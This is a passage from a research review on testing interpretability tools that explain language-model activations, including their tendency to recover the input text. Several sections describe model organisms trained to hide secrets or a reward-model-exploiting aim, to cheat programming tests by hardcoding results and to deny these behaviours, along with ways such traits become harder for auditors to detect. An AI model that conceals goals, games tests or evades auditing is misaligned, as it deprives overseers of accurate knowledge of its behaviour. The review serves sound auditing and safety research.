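Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, leave out the description, so that a poor explainer can't lower the score of a good feature. The evaluator sees four passages that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 105 features, human evaluators averaged 64%, rising to 78% for the strongest activations. The human evaluators were the researchers themselves, but their scores for individual features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

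The intruder test measures whether a feature follows a recognisable pattern. It can help show whether a poor description comes from the explainer, but it can't score the description. It would probably give high scores to single-word features like those in random models, because the intruder is obvious when the other four passages all have "papers" marked.

Another response is to describe what a feature does to the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed this in 2025. Paulo and colleagues, who had tried a version a year earlier, found a feature that made the model write words associated with reputation, although the contexts that activated it had no simple description and its detection score was only 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects on the output. A low score on new text may therefore mean that the researcher should have described the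 feature's effect instead of the contexts that activate it.

The remaining approach is to test explainers on functions whose correct descriptions are known. FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues released in 2023, provides synthetic functions for this purpose. An explainer examines a function's behaviour and describes it, and researchers compare that description with the correct one. Real features have no known correct description, and the results apply to them only if they resemble the synthetic functions.

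Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs themselves, rather than descriptions of their features, on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. If an SAE missed as many features in a real model, even perfect descriptions of the features it found would leave out most of what the model represents.

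## Questions with known answers and the shortcuts they allow

Testing on held-out text works for descriptions that cover many passages, but an explanation of one activation is about one point in one text. Researchers usually check such an explanation against a fact they already know, such as the text's topic or the user's occupation. That fact is normally stated in the text or easy to infer from it, so an explainer may be able to pass the test through text inversion alone.

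### Five tests for natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five such tests to track their NLAs during training. In each test, a grader reads the NLA's explanations and tries to infer the known fact. The tests include classifying texts, inferring traits of a user, and recognising that an assistant gave a particular answer out of ethical concern.

In another of the five, the activations come from a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marks the correct option every time or a wrong option every time, and the explanation should reveal which. Bazzani and Mossing point out that this is a fact about the text. Anyone who can answer the questions can tell whether the squares are right without knowing whether they influenced the model.

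Scores on the five tests improved during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On classification, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may lack the needed information, the test may be noisy, or some information may be hard to put into words.

They also say that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five tests, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with each other. That is reasonable, but an NLA's scores could rise just as much from recovering the input text better as from reading the model's state better.

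The same team trained some of its verbalizers to answer questions, and simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered their scores by about 10 points. For comparison, it also trained oracles to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens before an activation. After two or three million such examples, these oracles ignored the question in the black-square test and tried to write out the preceding text, which made the text inversion unusually easy to see.

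### Matching the verbalizers without any activations

Li and colleagues tested whether common benchmarks require activations. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier work on verbalizers. In one, the target model reads text about the United States and the verbalizer has to name its currency. The other sets cover the origins of foods, athletes' sports and positions, the makers of products, and the constellations of stars.

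They compared two verbalizers with an ordinary copy of the same model, which received the input text and the question but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over the six sets:

| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA-trained verbalizer | Activations for every input token | 64% | 61% |
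| Patchscopes | One activation | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model | The input text | 64% | 68% |

Patchscopes did worst even though the scoring favoured it. The method inserts the activation into each layer of the verbalizer in turn, and it was marked correct if any of these insertions produced the right answer.

These results show that the benchmark doesn't require activations, but the verbalizers may have used them anyway. A second experiment tested whether the activations contained enough of the text to explain the verbalizers' success. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then gave an ordinary Llama only the rebuilt text. Llama's accuracy, averaged over the six sets, was again 64%. It did worse than the LatentQA-trained verbalizer on athletes' sports (76% against 84%) and better on the origins of foods (59% against 45%).

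Text rebuilt from a single activation was less accurate, and this approach then matched Patchscopes on only about half of the sets. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes the same two steps as a method, in which one model rebuilds the text and another answers from it, so the source of the answers is at least clear.

### When the verbalizer and the target know different things

To separate a verbalizer's own knowledge from the target model's, Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained only the target on their biographies. A verbalizer could then learn the attributes only from the target's activations.

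In the first version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes the names suggest, and the LatentQA-trained verbalizer averaged 33% accuracy over the six attributes. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and accuracy fell to under 4%. When the verbalizer read activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

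A third version used invented names for the attributes too. The next table gives average accuracy depending on which model had learned these facts:

| Who had learned the invented facts | LatentQA-trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 24% | 35% |
| Only the verbalizer | 27% | 37% |

The bottom row is the most informative because the target had never seen these people, so its activations could contain their names but not their favourite foods. The verbalizers still did about as well as when the target knew the facts. Some of their success could be lucky guessing, since the version used for the last two rows had at most ten possible values per attribute, but knowledge in the target didn't raise the scores.

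The zeros in the top row are weaker evidence because a verbalizer may be unable to name an invented food that wasn't in its training data, even if it can detect something unusual in the activation. The shuffled version avoids this problem because its answers are real foods and countries. The activations still may not have held the shuffled facts in a readable form. On the invented facts, a linear probe trained on the target's activations reached only about 25%.

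A verbalizer from another model family would share less knowledge with the target model, but this approach worked poorly. The LatentQA method averaged about 8% on the original benchmark when Ministral read Llama's activations. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs that the two models answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

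These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and two older methods. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* confirms, using secret words, that later oracles can recover some information that researchers trained into a target but didn't include in the input. The earlier results therefore don't rule out that verbalizers can report information only the target has, but they do show that a correct answer is poor evidence of this unless the test separates the target's information from the verbalizer's.

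### Four controls

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the current concern about oracles to tests by Jakkli and colleagues in March 2026. Those tests found invented details, vague answers and text inversion. Of one oracle's answers about 33 reasoning transcripts, 49% were vague or generic. Other answers had the right general idea but the wrong subject. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described arranging the letters of "BANANA".

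The same experiments illustrate four controls, each of which removes a different shortcut.

**No activations.** Researchers ask the oracle the question without giving it an activation, which shows what it can answer from the wording and its own weights. They tried this with Qwen3, a Chinese model whose answers omit or contradict some facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. An oracle made from Qwen3 seemed able to extract these facts from the target's activations, but it sometimes revealed more when it received none. Training it to answer questions had apparently weakened its own censorship, so its answers couldn't show what censored knowledge the target had.

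A **text-only** test gives a language model the text and the same question but no activations. The result depends heavily on how much text the model gets. In one task, the oracle had to explain why a reasoning model was about to write "Wait" and change course. About 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. Removing the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300. A language model that saw only the few tokens at the tested positions explained none of 181 cases, but 51 when it also saw the original problem.

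The result also depends on the reader. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language, after removing documents that revealed the answer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the document. They call this latent knowledge, meaning something the model has picked up but can't report when asked.

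Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained information that Qwen, a weaker reader, had missed. The verbalizer had also first learned to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.6's analyses of texts. This training may have made it better than plain Qwen at drawing conclusions about an author, which may be another reason the explanations helped.

**Mismatched activations.** The oracle gets the same question with an activation from a different input. If its answer stays the same, the activation didn't determine it. This control catches failures like the one in Jakkli and colleagues' number test, where the oracle had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems and kept giving 10 and 12 whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369. But an oracle that only recovers the input text would pass easily, because a different input usually has different text.

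One control uses identical tokens from different contexts, so that only the preceding text differs. In one version, the target worked on a problem that gave either a swimming pool's length and width or only its floor area. The researchers took 54 neutral fragments that appeared in its reasoning in both contexts, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both contexts on 53 of the 54 fragments, and it never identified what was missing.

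A related experiment edited the target's earlier reasoning to change why the target stopped, but kept the tokens at the stopping point the same. The oracle sometimes updated its explanation correctly, but every time it did, it repeated a keyword from just before the tested tokens. For example, when the edited reasoning checked the last digit of 17 × 23, the oracle mentioned digits, but "units digit" was in the text immediately before.

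The oracle did better when researchers changed the target's activations directly. At every step, they shifted the activations towards the concept of pirates, but so slightly that the output remained nearly identical. The oracle detected a change that a language model reading the output missed. Recovering the visible text could hardly have helped here. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one concept, and an artificial change to a model's activations may be easier to detect than what its activations normally represent.

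### AObench

Bauer and colleagues built these lessons into AObench, a set of eleven tasks for activation oracles:

| Task | What a good oracle does |
|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | Gives different answers for the same tokens from different contexts |
| Hallucination | Doesn't invent details about the model's reasoning |
| Missing information | Notices that a problem lacks a fact the model needs |
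| Sycophancy | Detects that the model is telling the user what they want to hear |
| Taboo | Names a secret word that the model avoids |
| PersonaQA | Answers questions about the instructions the model was given |
| MMLU prediction | Predicts the answer the model would give if interrupted |
| Number prediction | Names the numbers in an equation |
| Vagueness | Describes the reasoning in specific terms |
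| Domain confusion | Identifies the subject of the problem |
| Backtracking | Predicts that the model is about to revise its reasoning |

Because guessing pays better on some tasks than on others, the scores are adjusted for chance. A standard formula works like Denamganaï's gain, with chance as the floor:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right on average, so if an oracle gets 58% right, its score adjusted for guessing is (0.58 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.44.

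The original training recipe for Qwen3-8B averaged 0.244 on AObench, and the improved one averaged 0.435. If all the tasks had four options, that would be a rise from about 43% to 58% correct. The largest single gain, to 0.310, came from replacing the LatentQA questions. To make the new ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations there. Sonnet had no access to the activations, so whether they contained the answer was an educated guess. Further gains came from using activations from several layers, training on text that the target itself had written, and injecting the activation more strongly.

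The average combines tasks that differ in how well they resist text inversion. An oracle can name the numbers in an equation or the subject of a problem by recovering the text. Activation sensitivity is a stricter test. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on it too, so better recovery of nearby tokens probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Their specificity score also rose, from 0.08 to 0.21, but is still low.

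They document two ways in which the choice of measurement can make the same oracle look useless or useful.

On a sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance, and an AUC of 0.83. It tended to answer "No" to everything, but it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases than in the others, and the AUC measures only this ranking. Adjusted for chance, the accuracy is 0 and the AUC is 0.66.

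Bauer and colleagues recommend the AUC and argue that Jakkli and colleagues' near-chance results came mostly from this bias towards "No". The bias can't fully explain them, because the AUC in the earlier sycophancy test was only 0.60, although that test had just 20 examples and used a larger model. The AUC better measures whether the oracle has picked up a signal. But a user who reads the answer still sees "No", and needs labelled examples to find a better threshold.

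The number of activations also affects the score. When the oracle had to explain why the target was about to change course, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations, it matched Qwen3-8B given the full text, and with 50 it did better. AObench therefore supplies at least 20 by default.

More activations also make it easier to recover the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. The longest passage its explanations copied from the source averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A test that gives an oracle 50 activations may reward it for recovering the text, though a test with only one may not show everything it can do.

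The oracle's win over Qwen3-8B, which was given the full text, doesn't settle this concern, because the oracle had been trained to answer questions about reasoning and the ordinary model had not. Bauer and colleagues trained a fairer competitor with the same objective, giving it all the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. This is still the most important comparison to add to AObench, because it would show how much of the score comes from training and how much from activations.

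### Calculations in a single forward pass

Mental arithmetic offers a test in which the text doesn't contain the answer. A model that has to answer a maths problem immediately does any intermediate steps inside one forward pass, the run through its layers that produces the next token. An explanation of the activation just before the answer might reveal those steps.

Bazzani and Mossing tried this with 4,913 problems. A language-model judge saw each problem and the model's answer, and checked whether any of five explanations named a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formulas for the roots of a polynomial. This standard is lenient because a verbalizer that recognises a question about polynomial roots can name a suitable technique without detecting what the model did.

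They compare their test with an earlier one by Hu and Greenblatt, which examined the content of the explanations more closely. The earlier test used about 900 competition problems and the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Graders checked the explanations for the method, the intermediate values, the final answer and a coherent path between them.

A few explanations were impressive. Asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma correctly answered 2, and the explanation gave the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the result. Most explanations were much less coherent, even for the 123 easiest problems. They often listed several methods and numbers, with nothing to show which ones the model had used. Gemma answered 763 of the problems incorrectly, and only two explanations gave a reasonably clear account of the mistake.

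One of the two concerned the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma wrote 561. The explanation described a search for the smallest "pseudoprime" or "Carmichael" number. Since 561 is the smallest Carmichael number (a composite number that passes a common test for primes), the explanation appears to reveal a hidden step behind the answer.

But Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer. Gemma itself mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts when asked to make up an explanation from the same information. A verbalizer that recovered the problem and the answer could have guessed the mistake the same way.

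The steering results were inconclusive. Editing the explanation and steering the model in the corresponding direction changed its answer to 6. But across 65 promising problems, such edits corrected 11 answers, and edits taken from other problems corrected 10, so almost any steering may be enough to change a wrong answer.

Reconstruction scores didn't help either. Reconstructions from the real explanations were no more accurate than could reasonably be expected from invented ones. For Qwen, the NLA's reconstructions differed between problems but barely changed when the numbers in a problem did, so the score can't show that an intermediate value in the text came from the activation.

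An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave cleaner answers but had the same weakness. When it received activations from the problem text, it wrote out a solution even where the target model had got the problem completely wrong, apparently because it solved the problem itself. At other times it gave a coherent solution to a different problem, which occasionally had the same answer.

### What the controls cannot exclude

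An oracle can pass all four controls by recovering the earlier text and reasoning about it. Suppose it is given an activation from "That means we only need to" in the swimming-pool problem and correctly reports that the length is missing. The answer requires an activation, changes when the activation comes from another problem, and can't come from the fragment alone. But the oracle may have recovered "floor area of 250 m²" from the activation and inferred that the length was missing, even if the target model never did. A text-only baseline would detect this only if its reader were as good at the task as the oracle.

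A tie with a strong text-only baseline is ambiguous too. The baseline is often a copy of the target, so it computes much the same activations as the target when it reads the text, and it could match an oracle that reads those activations faithfully. Bauer and colleagues argue that in that case oracles would still be useful for finding out whether a particular activation contains some information, or for auditing a different model, but not for monitoring.

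Failure is just as hard to interpret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, some oracles failed to name a concept that a probe could still find inside the oracle itself.

Changing the target by steering or further training removes the text shortcut, because the input no longer determines the answer. Researchers know what they changed, but they must still assume that the target represents the change as they intended.

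## Hidden traits planted in models, and auditing games

Researchers can train a secret or a hidden aim into a model and then test whether an explainer finds it. They run this model, called a model organism, on ordinary prompts, pass its activations to the explainer, and compare the explainer's answer with what they planted. They score either the explainer alone or an agent that uses it as one of several tools.

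The text doesn't contain the secret, so text inversion can reveal it only if the text gives clues. Suppose a model trained to hide the word "leaf" has just told the user that the thing grows on a branch and turns red in autumn. An oracle could recover that hint and guess the word, as a human player would. A strict test therefore uses activations from text without hints.

### Secret words

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on three kinds of organism built by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues. For the Taboo task, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B each learned to give hints about one word, such as "moon", without saying it. For the User Gender task, a model learned to assume that the user was male or female and to deny knowing the user's gender. In the third task, Llama-3.3-70B followed an instruction written in base64, a standard text encoding, and kept it secret. This task protects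 less well against text inversion, because an oracle that recovered the encoded string might decode it.

The oracles were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models. When asked directly for the secret, the oracle was right 21% of the time on Taboo and 59% on the encoded instructions, compared with 4% and 52% for the best earlier white-box method (one that uses the model's internals). The best black-box method, which uses only the model's text, had the organism continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks and did worse on the third.

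Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt Li and colleagues' test, using invented people with shuffled attributes that only the target model had learned. Oracles for open models named about 14% of the attributes, compared with 5% for an untrained copy of the model, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 named 35%. These scores are low, but the oracles could not have achieved them by recovering the input text, because the prompt contained only a name.

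### How far to trust one answer

An oracle that is right 21% of the time would be useful if its user could tell which answers to believe. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracle often answers even when it has little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of assigning a confidence to an answer. The comparison used four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on the secret-word task, with 20 words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, for a total of 6,000 samples per method and oracle. Without activations, an oracle would receive the same input for every word and could be right at most 5% of the time.

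A confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the accuracy and confidence are averages within the bin. They also report the AUC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones by confidence. The table gives the range over the four oracles:

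| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability of the label "very high" among five labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| The probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Forced choice among the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

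The confidence score that the oracle writes doesn't help predict whether its answer is right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right on only 21.7% of samples, so its calibration error was 0.783 (1 − 0.217).

Forced choice, which picks the candidate word to which the oracles assign the highest probability, does best. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the candidates. The oracles instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. On those same samples, forced choice found the right word in a third to a half of cases, so the oracles had extracted more information than their free-text answers showed.

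Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor looking for an unknown aim has no list of candidates. Even their free-text scoring relies slightly on such a list, since it treats the first candidate word that appears anywhere in the output as the answer. They suggest that auditors check the most confident answers first, ranked by agreement or by the probability of the answer.

Bauer and colleagues filtered answers by agreement, a method they call consensus sampling. They asked an oracle for each secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy without the filter was 46.6%. The filter kept answers for 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were right. The higher accuracy came with lower coverage. At these rates, an auditor with 1,000 questions would get 194 answers from the filtered oracle, about 183 of them right, while the unfiltered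 oracle would give about 466 right answers.

Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be false. For example, an oracle that answered "12" to every arithmetic problem would agree with itself perfectly. The 94.3% figure therefore applies to secret words, and a user would need questions with known answers to find out whether it holds for another task.

### Oracles that miss their own target's secret

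One might expect an oracle to read a suspect model better after training on that model's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva found the opposite. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy. The table gives results for the organisms that had trained only on the word game and were willing to give hints:

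| The oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| An organism hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| An organism hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot is in the oracle and depends on which organism the oracle was trained on. Given activations from an organism that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" organism gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on the "moon" organism did the reverse. Cancelling the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the missing word.

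This is likely because the hidden word left a trace in all the activations the oracle trained on but was never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to treat it as background. The evidence comes from one small model and five words. With model organisms trained to refuse questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller. Still, the result gives auditors a reason to train an oracle on an earlier version of the suspect model, if they have one.

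### The reward-model game

An auditor is more likely to be looking for an aim that explains many odd behaviours than for a single fact such as a secret word. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such an aim. One team trained a model with a hidden objective, and three of the four teams that then investigated the model found it. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but agents can play it many times.

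Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used agents to test NLAs on a Claude Haiku 3.5 version of the same organism. Chatbots are commonly trained with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The organism was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. It was then trained to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Its hidden aim is to do whatever it believes a reward model will score highly.

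The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it did not know the original paper. It could always talk to the organism, and in some runs it also had an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for the training data. The auditor won if its report established that the organism knew its habits were documented reward-model biases. Naming the Oxford study or finding internals in which the organism labelled its behaviour this way counted, but merely listing odd habits did not.

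Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric from an earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this rubric gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, and then froze it for all the runs. The added clause is defensible, but it favours tools that produce statements about internals. Agreement on the reports used for tuning also overstates how well a grader will do on new ones.

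The value of the NLA depended on what else the agent had:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | No gain, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | More wins | No reliable gain |

Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents without access to training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

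Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search everything. The invented documents were in the pretraining data, but agents with full access mostly searched the later training stages, where they expected the problem to be. A win rate therefore depends on the auditor's assumptions as well as its tools. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already noticed with the idea of reward-model bias.

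The comparison with SAEs is uneven. Bricken and colleagues had found that agents could win with an SAE trained on the organism's own data but not with one trained on data without the invented documents. The first SAE may have worked as an elaborate tool for searching that data. To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text. But the NLA began as a copy of the organism, which had been trained on the documents, so its weights could already have contained information about the Oxford study.

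They acknowledge this and interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the organism's knowledge. An auditor may not mind where a correct lead comes from, but the source matters for judging whether the explanation is true of the activation. The mentions of reward-model bias were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn, which suggests that the activation had some influence. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct test.

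The choice of layer mattered a lot. The winning NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth the same team used in its five tests with known answers, named some of the organism's specific biases but never mentioned reward models. The team's usual choice would therefore have missed the organism's aim. Torrielli and colleagues saw a similar effect in their largest Qwen model, where an oracle's accuracy on secret words was 6% with activations from half depth and 41% with those from three-quarters depth. They chose the depth that gave the most correct answers, which an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't do.

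The game also doesn't penalise false alarms. A tool that reported reward-model bias in every model it examined would do very well on this organism. Running the same agents on models with no planted aim would show how often they raise false alarms.

### Fifty-six organisms

Testing a tool on one organism can't show whether it works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 organisms, built from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 planted behaviours that include flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests by hardcoding the expected results. Each behaviour appears in four organisms. Two learned it from synthetic documents that describe it, and two from transcripts that demonstrate it. In each pair, one organism was then trained only on examples of not confessing, and the other was also penalised for confessing.

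An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each organism 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. This criterion is lenient, but it applied to every tool, so comparisons between tools are still fair. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any activations. It had another language model write many varied openings, which the organism continued as raw text.

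The five white-box tools included an activation oracle, an SAE and methods that steer the model. The table gives their average uplift over chat alone, in percentage points:

| How the organism learned the behaviour | Trained on examples of not confessing | Also penalised for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Transcripts demonstrating it | About 0 | −3.8 |

On the easiest group (top left of the table), the oracle was one of the two best white-box tools and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. One organism was quietly hostile to laws regulating AI. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the oracle, although two text-only tools reached 15. The team had refined its tools on 12 organisms, including this one, so the result may overstate how well the tools would do on a new model.

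Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces the right evidence and the agent fails to use it. For the organism that hardcoded test results, the SAE found features about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering the organisms towards honesty even lowered the agent's success rate, to 22.3%, because the organisms admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

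Uplift therefore measures the tool and the agent together. A low value doesn't show that the explanations were wrong, because a better agent might get more from the same text.

### Whether planted traits are too easy to find

The main objection to all of these tests is that planting a trait by narrow training may make it unusually visible. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 organisms. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the planted trait, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

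δ̄ⱼ = average of (hⱼ of the organism − hⱼ of the original)

For an organism trained on false facts about baking cakes, this vector decoded into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model write about baking. An agent given this information and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent given 50 chances but not this information did so for 39%.

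They attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. In support of this, removing the direction δ̄ made the organisms worse at predicting their training documents and made two of the three tested models better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left few or no traces. An explainer might therefore find a planted trait through a constant signal that a naturally acquired trait would lack.

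Minder and colleagues also found that they could weaken the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts had a considerable effect. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for finding the general subject. In some models the mixing also weakened the planted belief.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on this remedy. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the training data for the Taboo and User Gender organisms, so the oracle's results on them are harder to attribute to narrow training. They also tested their oracle on Minder and colleagues' benchmark, using organisms trained on equal amounts of bad advice and chat. Without any tuning for the task, the oracle averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as the original method.

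AuditBench fits the objection better. The training data for its transcript-trained organisms was half demonstrations and half general conversation, and white-box tools gave almost no uplift in auditing them. The gains came on organisms trained on documents about the behaviour, as most of those in Minder and colleagues' sample were. AuditBench's two groups differ in other ways too, so mixing in general conversation may not be the cause.

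*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that mixing doesn't settle the matter. The researchers used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An oracle's success still varied widely between training methods, and the methods' ranking depended on the quirk, the model and the interpretability tool.

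Two patterns were more consistent. Organisms were often harder to read when they were made by recreating part of the model's original training with the quirk added to the data, which is closer to how a trait might arise by accident. Organisms that learned their quirk by imitating another organism's output were even harder to read. If natural traits resemble those in these harder organisms, scores on standard organisms are too optimistic.

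The bias can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that narrow training can damage a model. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms with the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into the words it makes most likely. Quirks were easier to read in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more of their ability to chat (0.61). These figures are rough, since they come from 19 organisms with only three quirks, but they imply that a tool may fail on an organism because training damaged the model, and might do better on a healthy one.

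So a success rate on planted traits can't be converted into a success rate on natural ones, and even the direction of the error is uncertain. A success does show that the tool can reveal information that isn't in the text, at least for that organism. The information came from the activations if the explainer shares no training with the organism beyond their common base model and does better than it would without the activations. The secret-word results with oracles trained on the original model meet both conditions. The NLA's wins in the reward-model game come close, but the NLA started as a copy of the organism and so shares more of its training than the first condition allows.

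Some evidence also comes from a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations kept mentioning the language well before the model wrote in it, as though the user's real language were not English. This led them to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A single success chosen for publication can't show how often the method works, but the objection about narrow training doesn't apply to this case.

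## Predicting behaviour when the prompt or the activation is changed

An accurate explanation of why a model did something should also indicate what the model would have done if the prompt had been different. Counterfactual simulatability scores an explanation by how much it helps someone predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this score to the reasons that models give for their own answers.

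*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks a model whether dolphins swim. The model answers "yes" because "all aquatic animals swim", so the user would expect a "yes" for starfish too. If the model answers "no" for starfish, its explanation has misled the user, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

A predictor can often guess the new answer without any explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a test in two phases. The predictor P sees the original input x, the model's answer y and the altered input x′, and predicts the answer to x′. It then makes the prediction again with the explanation e:

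first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

The uplift is how much the predictor's accuracy improves when it is given the explanations. If the predictor is right about 70 of 100 altered inputs without explanations and 78 with them, the uplift is 8 percentage points.

This score is harder to game than most. Copying the input into the explanation adds nothing, because the predictor already has the input. Guessing plausible causes adds nothing either if the predictor is strong, because it can guess them as well as a verbalizer can. But a true explanation can score poorly if it reports information that the model doesn't use, because that information won't improve any prediction.

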